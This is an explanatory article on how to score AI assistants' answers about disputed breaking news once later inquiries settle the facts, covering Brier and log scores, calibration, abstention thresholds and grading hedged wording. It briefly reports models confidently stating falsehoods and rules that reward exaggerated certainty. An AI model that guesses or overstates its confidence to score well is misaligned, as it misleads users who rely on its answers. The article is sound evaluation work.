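# Scoring AI answers on disputed breaking events once the truth emerges later

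## What it means to score an answer after the facts are known

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions about news events within hours, often before anyone has established what happened. One way to judge these answers is to save them, wait until an investigation settles the facts, and then measure how much confidence each answer expressed in claims that proved true and in those that proved false. The arithmetic comes from forecasting, where people have long graded probabilities against outcomes, but here it is applied to events that have already happened and whose facts emerge later.

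In an invented case, an explosion destroys a grain terminal in a northern country's port at nine in the evening on 3 March. Within the hour, the country's government accuses its southern neighbour of firing a missile. The southern government replies that a northern air-defence missile went astray and hit the terminal. At ten o'clock, somebody asks an AI assistant who did it. On 17 March, an international inquiry that has examined the debris reports that the missile was northern, confirming the southern government's account. Evaluators can now score the ten o'clock answer. The 2026 strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab raised a real question of this kind.

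In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,166 US adults in late August 2026, 15% got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, according to the newsletter Plainspoke (2026). *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news this way say they run into inaccurate information at least sometimes. Pew did not check the answers, so this figure reflects users' impressions. An earlier Pew study, summarized by MediaPost, found that only 1% of Americans go to a chatbot first when a story breaks, compared with 28% who go to a search engine.

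### The terms

A claim is a single statement of fact about an event that someone can later judge true or false. "A southern missile hit the terminal" is a claim, but "The south is a menace to the region" is not, because examining the debris could not settle it. An assistant's answer usually contains several claims, such as whose missile it was, how many people died and when it hit, and some may turn out to be true and others false.

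The resolution is the later finding that settles whether a claim was true, together with its date and source. In the example, it is the inquiry's report of 17 March. The evidence cut-off is the time after which new information no longer counts in judging what the assistant could have known. In the example, it is ten o'clock on 3 March. The debris analysis therefore counts in judging whether the claim was true, but not whether the assistant should have known better.

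An assistant's training ends months before the events people ask about, so it has to search for current web pages, a step called retrieval, and compose its answer from them. An hour after the explosion, those pages will mostly carry the two government statements and copies of them. If the assistant finds ten articles repeating the northern accusation, they all come from one source.

It can then treat the claim in several ways.

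| Answer at ten o'clock on 3 March | Treatment of the claim |
|---|---|
| "A southern missile hit the terminal." | Flat assertion |
| "A southern missile reportedly hit the terminal." | Hedge |
| "The northern government says a southern missile hit the terminal." | Attribution |
| "It is too early to say whose missile it was." | Abstention |

A hedge is wording that lowers the commitment to a claim, such as "reportedly", "likely" or "not confirmed". Attribution assigns the claim to a named source rather than asserting it in the assistant's own voice. In an abstention, the assistant declines to say whether the claim is true. If the inquiry later finds the claim false, an answer that asserted it without a hedge or attribution is a confident error.

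The other wordings avoid that label, but they are not equally good answers. "Reportedly" lowers the commitment by an unspecified amount. The attributed sentence is true because the northern government did say so, but a reader may well still believe the missile was southern. The abstention cannot be false, but an assistant that abstained on every question would be useless, even though it would never commit a confident error. Counting confident errors is therefore too crude a measure, and the scoring has to give credit for justified confidence as well.

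### The procedure

The work runs in five steps.

1. **Choose the question.** Researchers write down the claim while it is still open, and with it the kind of finding that would settle it: "Did a missile fired by southern forces hit the terminal?", to be settled by the published report of an independent inquiry. If they chose the question after the inquiry they could pick, without meaning to, the disputes in which assistants look foolish.
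2. **Save the answers with time stamps.** Every assistant gets the same wording at the same hour. The record needs the whole answer, the links it cites, the version of the product and the exact time, because the same question on 4 March would meet different web pages and perhaps a different model.
3. **Wait.** This may take two weeks or several years, and some disputes never end in a finding. Nobody touches the saved answers in the meantime.
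4. **Resolve.** Somebody compares the claim with the finding and records true, false or still unsettled, with the date and the source. It helps if that person has not seen the answers.
5. **Score.** The researchers translate each answer's wording into a degree of confidence in the claim and compare it with the resolution. They do this with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. An answer that gave the southern missile a 70% chance does worse than one that gave it 50%, and better than one that gave it 95%.

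To avoid the wait, an evaluator can test a model on an old dispute with a known outcome, giving it only news from before the outcome. However, later information sometimes gets in. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) describes a forecasting test in which each question came with ten news snippets. The search was supposed to exclude anything newer than the question, but it returned some later articles. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) measures such leaks in collections of fact-checked claims. In one collection, 4.1% of the evidence dated from after the claim, and for 70.4% of the claims the five top-ranked pieces of evidence were the same with or without the late material. That leak was small, but a single late article that contains the verdict is enough to give away the answer.

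The model may also have read about the outcome during training. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites research finding that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome does not reliably stop it from using that knowledge. An answer saved at ten o'clock on 3 March avoids both problems because the finding did not yet exist.

### Fact tests and forecasts

In an ordinary fact test, the examiner already has the answer key when asking the question, even if the test is built on the day's news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six AI models with web search over fourteen days in February 2026. Each question and its correct answer came from a BBC article published that day. One question asked how many children were among the nine victims of a mass shooting in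 Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The BBC article said six, so GPT-5 lost the point when it answered five, citing *People* magazine. If a coroner had later corrected the figure, the mark would have stayed the same, because the study had no step for rechecking the key.

Suzgun and colleagues also ran one day's questions without answer options, and the graders marked hedged non-answers such as "I could not find..." as wrong. That is fair when the task is to find an answer in a published article. But in the grain terminal example, the same rule would penalize an assistant for admitting at ten o'clock that nobody knows yet.

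A fact test can also replace a disputed question with one about what somebody said, which can be settled. For example, "Whom did the northern government blame?" has a correct answer within the hour. An assistant could answer every such question correctly and still tell its users, wrongly and without hedging, that the south fired the missile.

Some benchmarks exclude unsettled matters on purpose. *LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) tests how well models search the web. To create each question, GPT-5.1 reads a cluster of articles about one event and writes a question with a short answer. Its instructions are to avoid "facts that are likely to change over time", such as the number of victims, questions with more than one possible answer, and questions of the form "one report said X, another report said Y". "Whose missile was it?", asked on 3 March, would break nearly all of these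 rules. If the articles do not support a good question, GPT-5.1 should skip the event.

This choice is sensible for a test of searching, because changing answers would muddle the result. Zhang and colleagues say they are working on an extension for answers that change as events unfold. But the choice limits what the scores mean. The best system answered 90% of the human-checked questions correctly, and we can infer little from that figure about how it would handle the grain terminal.

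Their material did include one question about responsibility, on which US agency carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock in September 2025. Many leading models answered correctly without internet access, inferring that it was probably the CIA because of the agency's long history of covert operations. But a habit of naming the most likely suspect gives the wrong answer whenever someone else is responsible, and a single correct answer cannot distinguish good judgement from this habit. Scoring after the fact therefore has to cover many events and take into account the assistant's confidence in each answer as well as the name it gave.

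Forecasting supplies the tools for scoring an answer after the facts are known. The two tasks look alike to whoever has to state a probability, because the answer is unknown now and will be known later. But a forecast concerns something that has not happened. "Will the two countries be at war by June?" has no true answer on 3 March for anyone to find. If a missile has already hit a port, the question of who fired it does have a true answer. There is debris on the quay, there may be radar tracks, and some officers may know who fired. Much of the early public evidence is testimony from parties with a reason to lie, so a good answer depends on weighing that testimony, whereas a forecaster would more often project a trend.

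An election forecast resolves on election night, but a disputed fact resolves only if somebody investigates and publishes the findings, which the people holding the evidence may not want. Li and colleagues, whose questions concerned the course of a war, gave each development at least a week and labelled it as not having occurred if it had not happened by the time they wrote, while warning that it still might. The truth about the grain terminal, by contrast, does not change with time. If no inquiry has reported by June, the claim is unsettled, and marking it false would be a mistake.

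### Where the idea comes from

*Design Sketches*, published by the research organisation Forethought in December 2025, proposes technologies to help people work out what to trust, and it describes the parts of this procedure separately. One proposal, "reliability tracking", covers public figures such as pundits, politicians and chief executives. Software would collect a person's past statements, timestamp specific claims, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would check factual claims against primary sources and predictions against later events, check whether the person kept their promises, and combine the results into a rating that readers could inspect.

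This sorting is difficult when an event is disputed. "A southern missile hit the terminal" is worded as a factual claim, but on 3 March no trustworthy primary source exists to check it against, so the software would have to hold it back and grade it later, as it does a prediction. Forethought offers only tentative answers to the related problems. It suggests averaging over the plausible readings of a vague statement, and either letting users name the sources they trust on controversial subjects or marking those subjects as controversial. It also worries that a rating would reward people for being boring or for deleting statements that have aged badly. The concern about rewarding boringness applies directly to assistants that abstain too much.

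Another of the five proposals, "epistemic virtue evals", would publicly test AI systems for qualities such as calibration. In a well-calibrated system, claims given 70% confidence prove true 70% of the time. Forethought would measure this by applying proper scoring rules to the probabilities a system states. It would also score clarity, penalizing "hedging that hides commitments", and separately extract every claim a careful reader could attribute to the system and check each against sources. Combining these scoring methods with the time stamps and delayed checking of the tracking proposal would cover most of the five steps, but Forethought did not combine them for disputed news and presented both proposals as sketches. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind argue more broadly that trustworthy AI agents must show competence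 and "robust falsifiability", but they also offer a framework without a trial on news.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have carried out all five steps on disputed claims about past events. Li and colleagues come closest. They studied the opening days of the 2026 Middle East conflict, which began after the tested models had finished training, and chose 11 points in time between 27 February and 6 March. For each point, they gave the models only news published beforehand and asked three to five questions, 42 in all, requesting a probability at the end of each answer. Two researchers read every answer and extracted the probability by hand, and the team archived the full texts so that others could compare them with later events. But the questions concern future events ("Is Iran likely to retaliate militarily in response to the strikes?"), the models received a prepared package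 of news, whereas a public assistant would have run its own search, and the researchers say they did not intend a conventional benchmark.

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is closer in subject but further away in method. It uses 737 news events from November 2025, with dated evidence on each. OpenAI's model o4-mini wrote 4,392 claims from this material, and human reviewers checked and corrected them. The models under test then saw the evidence available three days before the headline, on the day, or three days after, and had to label each claim real, fake or ambiguous. The test therefore has a true evidence cut-off and can give credit for "not yet known". It doesn't include probabilities or saved answers from the assistants people use. Human reviewers set the answer key from the collected evidence, which ends three days after the headline. On that timetable, the inquiry into the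 grain terminal would have come eleven days too late to be included.

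## How proper scoring rules reward honest confidence

Weather forecasters faced this problem long before chatbots existed. A forecaster who knows how the office scores forecasts may get a better score by issuing one he or she doesn't believe. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) called this "hedging" or "playing the system". "Hedging" here does not mean the cautious wording in an assistant's answers. Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed having forecasters state probabilities and scoring these with a formula that leaves nothing to gain from playing the system.

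For a claim that is either true or false, the Brier score is

(p − x)²

where p is the probability that the assistant gave the claim, and x is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Lower is better. Suppose the assistant in the grain terminal example gave the southern missile 70% at ten o'clock on 3 March. The inquiry finds that the missile was northern, so x is 0 and the score is 0.49. If the missile had been southern, the score would have been 0.09. Brier added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so the scores in the 1950 paper are twice as large as these and run from 0 to 2.

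### Why the honest report scores best

At ten o'clock the assistant cannot know which of these scores it will get. What matters is the expected score, which averages the possible scores according to how likely each one is. Call the assistant's actual degree of belief q. By its own lights there is a chance q that the claim is true, which would cost (1 − p)², and a chance 1 − q that it is false, which would cost p². The expected score is therefore

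q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and multiplying this out gives

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The assistant cannot change q(1 − q), which comes from not knowing the answer. Its report affects only (p − q)², which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The honest report therefore has the lowest expected score, which makes the rule proper.

With a true belief of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 0.5 gives 0.25, and reporting 1 gives 0.30. The expected score rises by the square of the distance between the report and the true belief, so overstating by 0.2 worsens it as much as understating by 0.2.

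The other common rule is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gave to the true outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace it to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Higher is better here, and a perfect answer scores 0. The expected score is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), whose slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is again zero only at p = q. The table shows the expected scores under both rules, using natural logarithms, for an assistant whose true belief is 0.7. It also includes absolute error, which is not a proper rule.

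| Reported probability | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.30 |

In a 2007 journal article, Gneiting and Raftery call a proper rule strictly proper if every report other than the honest one scores worse, as with the Brier and log scores. They also prove that any strictly convex curve (one that bends upward throughout, with no straight stretch) generates a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many such rules. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) dates the first general result of this kind to McCarthy in 1956, and the spread of such rules through meteorology, economics and psychology to the 1970s.

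### A rule that rewards exaggeration

Absolute error, the distance between p and x without the square, rewards overconfidence, even though it looks like a more natural choice than squared error. An assistant that says 70% about a true claim has an error of 0.3. If it actually believes a claim is 70% likely to be true, its expected error is 0.7 − 0.4p, which falls as p rises. Reporting 0.7 gives 0.42 and reporting 1.0 gives 0.30, so the assistant does best by claiming a certainty it does not have. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, show that this is general. The expected absolute error is a straight line in p, so it is always lowest at 0 or 1, except when the assistant's actual belief is exactly one half and every report does equally well.

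This matters even if the assistants have no sign that they are being scored. Suppose two assistants find the same pages and draw the same conclusion, but one reports 70% confidence and the other reports certainty. Over many such claims, if seven in ten prove true, absolute error ranks the assistant that exaggerated its confidence first.

Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SocietyBench*, used absolute error to compare how well six leading models forecast real events. They collected news and social-media posts about five events, including a US–Iran conflict and the dispute over TikTok's sale in the United States. They changed the names and dates so that models could not rely on remembering what happened, then cut each timeline at 25 points. At each cut, the models gave probabilities that particular developments would occur within a set period, answering about 25,000 questions in each of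 two languages. Wang and colleagues convert the average error, weighted by question, into a score out of 100, on which answering 50% to everything earns exactly 50. They call this a calibration score, but when a development has a 70% chance of occurring, an honest answer of 70% earns an expected score of 58, while a falsely certain answer of 100% earns 70.

Wang and colleagues defend absolute error by arguing that the choice of rule does not affect the result. They rescored the answers with the Brier and log scores and report that the models stayed in the same order under both. However, they print figures from this check for only two of the six models, GPT-5.5 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. GPT-5.5 led by 11.0 points under absolute error, 13.4 under a rescaled Brier score and 19.6 under a rescaled log score. Wang and colleagues attribute the wider gaps to weaker models making more confident errors.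 The three scales are not really comparable, so the widening may mean little, but a lead built on exaggerated confidence would probably have shrunk or reversed. The ranking of this pair therefore looks sound. The bottom four models lie within two points of each other under absolute error, and a change of rule could easily reorder them.

### The price of a confident error

The Brier and log scores agree that honesty is best, but they disagree about how bad it is to be very sure and wrong.

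| Probability given to a claim that proves false | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | minus infinity |

The Brier score of a single claim cannot exceed 1, and a false claim to which the assistant gave a probability of 90% already scores 0.81. The log score has no limit on its penalty, so one false claim stated with a probability of 1 makes the assistant's average minus infinity, however good its other answers were.

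Evaluators usually avoid this by clipping, which means moving extreme probabilities back to a fixed limit. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses such scores to train models and clips at 0.001 and 0.999, so the worst possible log score is about −6.9. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that this penalizes extreme overconfidence less than the full rule would. Clipping also means that an assistant loses nothing by going from 99.9% to complete certainty.

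The choice of rule can decide which assistant scores better. Suppose one assistant gives ten claims 80% each and eight prove true. Another gives ten equally difficult claims 99.9% each and nine prove true. The bolder assistant wins on the Brier score, 0.10 to 0.16, because it was right more often. The cautious one wins on the log score, −0.50 to −0.69, because that rule penalizes the other's single mistake so heavily. Both results are valid and reflect different views of how much harm a near-certain falsehood does. There is a good case for the log score's harsher view when the claim is that one country has fired on another.

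A practical argument, however, favors the Brier score. An assistant that writes "A southern missile hit the terminal" has stated no probability, so the scorer has to supply one. If the claim is false, choosing 0.999 instead of 0.99 increases the log penalty by half but barely changes the Brier score. The log score would then depend more on the scorer's choice than on anything the assistant did. For answers in prose, it seems safer to rely mainly on the Brier score and report a clipped log score beside it.

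### Several rival explanations

Disputed events often have more than two possible explanations. A southern missile or a northern one might have hit the grain terminal, or grain dust inside it might have exploded. Brier's original formula covers such cases. The assistant spreads its probability over a list of explanations, exactly one of which must be true, and the score adds up the squared differences for all of them. The list usually needs an entry for "something else", because the inquiry may reach a finding that nobody listed.

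Suppose the assistant gives 60% to a southern missile, 30% to a northern one and 10% to a dust explosion. The inquiry settles on the northern missile. The Brier score is

0.6² + (0.3 − 1)² + 0.1² = 0.86

on the scale from 0 to 2. The log score needs only the probability of the explanation that proved true, so it is log 0.3, or −1.20. Both rules remain strictly proper with any number of explanations.

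The log score and the Brier score treat the wrong explanations differently. If the assistant had kept 30% on the northern missile but put 35% on each of the other two, its log score would be the same and its Brier score would improve to 0.735. The Brier score therefore adds a penalty for concentrating probability on one wrong culprit. Gneiting and Raftery describe a similar disagreement over forecasts of continuous quantities. The statistician José Bernardo held that only the probability placed at or very near the truth should count, while atmospheric scientists wanted credit for coming close. The Brier score's extra penalty seems reasonable when the wrong culprit is a country that might face retaliation.

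All this assumes that the probabilities add up to one, but they may not if the evaluator asks about each explanation separately. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 160 items from language and medical-research tests. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. When they asked about one label at a time, Jev's three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. They also tested an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by reading the probability of its next word. In 196 of 480 cases, it answered "no" to both a statement and its negation. An assistant with that fault could deny both that the missile was southern and that it was not.

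When the probabilities given to rival explanations add up to more than 1, the excess always worsens the Brier score. If three probabilities add up to 1.14, subtracting a third of the extra 0.14 from each improves the score by lowering it about 0.0065, whichever explanation proves true, provided none of them falls below zero. The gain is small, but a score should not depend on whether the evaluator asked one question or three, so it is better to ask for all the probabilities at once.

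### Why always saying 50% is safe and useless

An average Brier score cannot by itself tell an evaluator what went wrong. An assistant may get a poor average because its confidence doesn't match how often it is right, or because it cannot tell true claims from false ones. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated these in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). The evaluator sorts the claims into groups according to the probability the assistant gave them, and works out what share of each group proved true. Then

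Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the squared gap between the probability given to a group and the share of it that proved true, averaged over all claims. Despite the name, lower is better, and a perfectly calibrated assistant scores 0.
- Resolution is the squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the share in the whole set, averaged in the same way. Higher is better, because it means the assistant has separated claims that are mostly true from claims that are mostly false. This is a technical sense of the word, unconnected with the later finding that settles a claim.
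- Uncertainty is o(1 − o), where o is the share of true claims in the whole set. It depends on the claims and not on the assistant.

Consider 100 disputed claims, half of which prove true, and four assistants.

| Assistant | Reliability | Resolution (Murphy's sense) | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Says 80% or 20%, leaning the right way 8 times in 10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
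| Says 100% or 0%, right 8 times in 10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Says 100% or 0%, right 7 times in 10 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The assistant that always says 50% is perfectly calibrated on this set, and its penalty is 0.25 on every claim, whether true or false. But its resolution is zero, so someone who asks it about the grain terminal learns nothing. The assistants that are right eight times in ten have the same information, and the 0.04 difference between their scores comes entirely from overconfidence, which better wording could remove. The last assistant is right seven times in ten but still scores worse than the one that always says 50%, because it is certain every time.

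Brier's own data on 85 rain forecasts show a reliability problem, since it rained only half the time when the forecaster had given 80% or more. The forecasts were still informative, because rain was much rarer after low probabilities, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale. Diagnosing this kind of problem takes many claims. If an assistant gives 80% to only ten claims, anywhere from six to ten could easily prove true even with perfect calibration. A handful of disputed events is therefore enough for an average score but hardly enough to judge calibration.

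Beating the 0.25 benchmark also doesn't always require skill. If only 10% of the claims in a set are true, an assistant that always says 10% scores 0.09 without knowing anything about any individual claim. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper rule that averages scores over separate claims gives every constant answer the same expected score. They suggest comparing a forecaster's score with the best score an unskilled strategy could get.

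The mix of true and false claims therefore matters, particularly because models may lean towards disbelief. In the *SocietyBench* results, the six models averaged 76.1 points on developments that did not happen and 60.3 on those that did. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3 and 46.4 respectively. Wang and colleagues kept the two groups close to equal in size so that general scepticism would not be mistaken for skill. A collection of wartime accusations that mostly prove false would favour a sceptical model, regardless of how well it judged the evidence.

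A common adjustment is the skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the assistant's Brier score to that of a reference forecast. Against a reference score of 0.25, the assistant that scored 0.16 has a skill of 0.36. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although the advantage from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. The problem arises when the reference comes from the same claims that are being scored. According to Jolliffe and Stephenson, a reference rate from other data, such as earlier disputes of the same kind, keeps the rule proper.

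### When the assistant declines to answer

Most tests of AI models do not ask for probabilities. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores none, so a guess is always worth making. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a main reason why models still state falsehoods confidently after training meant to prevent it. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

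They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine mark answers right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". In their illustration, one model signals uncertainty and never makes things up, while a second is identical except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. The second gets the higher score. They argue that a few extra tests for honesty cannot offset this as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing. Web search does not solve the problem either, because guessing still earns a higher score whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer, as will often happen an hour after an explosion.

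Their proposal is to tell the model what level of confidence the test wants. Each question comes with an instruction to answer only if more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that has a chance p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering. It should answer if this is greater than 0. Multiplying by 1 − t turns the condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and adding pt to both sides leaves p > t. The penalty is exactly large enough to make answering worthwhile above the threshold and not below it.

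The penalty for an error is 1 point at a threshold of t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper mistakenly prints 2), and 9 points at t = 0.9. If an assistant is 70% confident that the missile was southern, saying so earns an expected 0.4 points when the threshold is 0.5. When the threshold is 0.75, the same answer loses an expected 0.2 points, so the assistant should say that it doesn't know.

Yes-or-no claims need a threshold above 0.5. An assistant is always at least 50% confident in one of the two answers, so with a threshold of 0.5 or less it would never have a reason to abstain. If it gives the southern missile a 30% probability, for example, it is 70% confident in "no". On a question about someone's birthday, by contrast, a model's best guess may have only a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

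Kalai and colleagues insist on stating the confidence threshold in the question. Without it, they say, no single model can be best, because some users want caution and others would rather have a guess. But people who ask an assistant about breaking news do not state a threshold. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of commercial systems that answer from retrieved documents, deliberately hid its penalty from the systems to measure how readily they abstain without being told to. It deducted 4 points for each error, which makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence. This is closer to how people use a public assistant, but the 80% threshold is then the evaluator's preference, and the assistant has no way to determine it.

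*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that in 1,000 trials without an instructed threshold, Google's Gemma 27B usually kept answering until its confidence fell below about 39%. Under a rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer and deducts 4 for a wrong one, answering at 40% confidence would lose 2 points on average. When given a threshold, the model adjusted its answering, but it gave its own confidence too little weight compared with the threshold.

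Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting answers into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignores how large an error is and how uncertain the model is. An answer such as "probably southern, but unconfirmed" fits none of these categories. A stated probability can express that uncertainty, and scoring it is exactly linked to scoring answers against a confidence threshold t. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a model's stated confidence as an answer at every threshold up to that confidence and as an abstention at every higher one. Multiplying the points by 1 − t keeps the penalties finite, so that a correct answer earns 1 − t and an error loses t. The average over all thresholds, weighted equally, is then proportional to correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the Brier score of the stated confidence.

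The Brier score can therefore represent a range of readers, from those content with a likely answer to those who need near-certainty, and it counts them all equally. The log score also covers every threshold but gives much more weight to the extreme ones. By a formula in Gneiting and Raftery, a reader who needs 99% confidence counts about 25 times as much as one who needs 50%, which is why the log score penalizes a confident error so much more. An assistant that says "70%" at ten o'clock lets the reader decide whether to treat the answer as a working assumption or as no answer at all.

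## Turning hedges, attributions and flat assertions into scores

Scoring rules need a probability, but an assistant asked about breaking news usually replies with a paragraph, so a grader has to estimate how much confidence the paragraph expresses in the claim being tested. Any misreading affects the score, because the Brier formula treats a grader's estimate of 0.7 the same as a 70% stated by the assistant.

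Suppose that at ten o'clock on 3 March an assistant gives this answer about the grain terminal:

> A missile fired by southern forces hit the grain terminal at about nine o'clock, killing at least four workers, according to the northern government. The south reportedly blames a stray air-defence missile. It has shelled the port twice this year.

### From a paragraph to a list of claims

The grader first splits the answer into statements that could each be true or false on their own. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) describes an early tool for this, FActScore, which broke AI answers into "atomic facts" and checked each one against Wikipedia. A later tool, Factcheck-Bench, added a step that rewrites each fact to make sense out of context. With that step, "It has shelled the port" would become "Southern forces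 have shelled the port". The grader then notes who asserts each claim and whether it is hedged.

| Claim | Who asserts it | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| A missile hit the terminal at about nine | Northern government | None |
| The missile was southern | Northern government | None |
| At least four workers died | Northern government | None |
| The south blames a stray air-defence missile | The assistant | "Reportedly" |
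| A stray air-defence missile hit the terminal | Southern government | None |
| Southern forces have shelled the port twice this year | The assistant | None |

Even this short answer is easy to misread. "According to the northern government" probably covers the whole first sentence, but a grader could apply it only to the death toll and record the southern missile as a flat assertion. "Reportedly" concerns whether the south made the accusation, not how likely a stray missile is. The last sentence doesn't mention the explosion but implies that the south caused it. Forethought's proposal to extract every claim a careful reader would attribute to the system would include that implication. Graders will probably disagree more about implications than about stated claims, so it makes sense to record them separately.

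The main score should come only from the claim that the researchers wrote down in advance, "A southern missile hit the terminal". Suppose an answer asserts six claims, including this one, with 95% confidence each, and only this one proves false. The answer's average Brier score over all six is 0.15, which looks better than the 0.25 that an honest 50% would get on the question the user asked.

Each grader then puts a probability on the registered claim, or a range if the wording is vague. A grader might write 50% because the answer seems evenly balanced or because its meaning is unclear, so graders could also record how sure they are that they have read the answer correctly. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, 2026) makes a similar distinction in assessing more than 200,000 posts about six earthquakes.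 A language model rated how plausible each post was from 1 to 5, given official damage estimates, and gave a separate score from 0 to 100 for its confidence in that rating.

### When graders agree

Several people should grade each answer independently, without knowing which assistant wrote it or how the dispute ended. For categories such as "hedged" and "unhedged", researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which is

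(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. If two graders agree on 80% of answers and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.5. When graders give probabilities, the average difference between their probabilities is easier to interpret than kappa.

A high kappa can be misleading, as *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) shows. Two team members coded how uncertain the wording of AI answers was, using three levels, and at first reached a kappa of only 0.498. They reread their definitions, coded the answers again and reached 1.0 on the 359 that both had coded. The first figure is probably a better guide to how well two people outside the team would agree. The two raters had also marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, although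 their rules counted these as abstentions. Both made this mistake on all 19 such replies in their shared sample, so they agreed perfectly on those replies. The team later reviewed the 468 factual replies that contained wording typical of a clarification request or refusal, and relabelled 247 of them as abstentions.

### How likely is "likely"?

In 1951 US intelligence analysts described an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc as "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who later led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, had meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In a 1964 essay, "Words of Estimative Probability", Kent proposed fixed meanings for such words, with "probable" standing for about 75%, give or take 12 points.

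Psychologists have since asked many groups of people to put numbers on these words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis of 20 such studies, which covers 52 expressions. Different groups broadly agreed about most of them. The exception was "possible", which some people took to mean almost no chance and others to mean about 50%. The average, about 37%, describes neither group well. Graders also can't score "unlikely" as 100% minus the value for "likely", because the two words' average values in the same data add up to 85%.

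A scorer could use the average for each word as the assistant's probability. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) argue that single values make hedges look more precise than they are to readers. They had GPT-5 mini phrase correct answers to exam questions with varying confidence, in seven languages. Ten people per language then gave a lower and an upper bound for how likely the AI seemed to think its answer was correct. The ranges averaged 23 percentage points in English and 29 in Hindi. Japanese speakers gave lower values than the others to the most confident phrases, while Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the least confident ones. The team dropped six participants who put a confident phrase below 40% or a doubtful one above 60%, so ordinary readers may differ more than the data show.

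There is a simple way to carry this spread into the score. The evaluator works out a Brier score for each reader's interpretation and averages the results. If the readers' probabilities have mean m and variance v, the average is

(m − x)² + v

where x is again the outcome, 1 or 0. The variance is an extra penalty for vagueness. Suppose an answer calls a southern missile "possible", and half the readers take this as 5% and half as 50%. The mean is 27.5% and the variance is 0.051. If the claim is false, the score is 0.126, compared with 0.076 for an assistant that had stated 27.5%. Scoring the readers' mean alone would treat the two answers as equally good. The extra term is also a reason to use more than two graders, because two people cannot give a reliable estimate of the spread.

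### Letting a model do the reading

Grading thousands of saved answers by hand would be expensive, but language models give common probability words roughly the same values people do. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions, and the models' average values ranked the expressions in the same order as people's. Most models gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher values than people do, and the average for "possible" was about 51%. Terranova and colleagues got good results from a simpler tool that finds the most similar phrases already rated by people and averages their values. On new phrases, it missed the human average by 7.5 points, while a language model fine-tuned for the task missed by 18.3.

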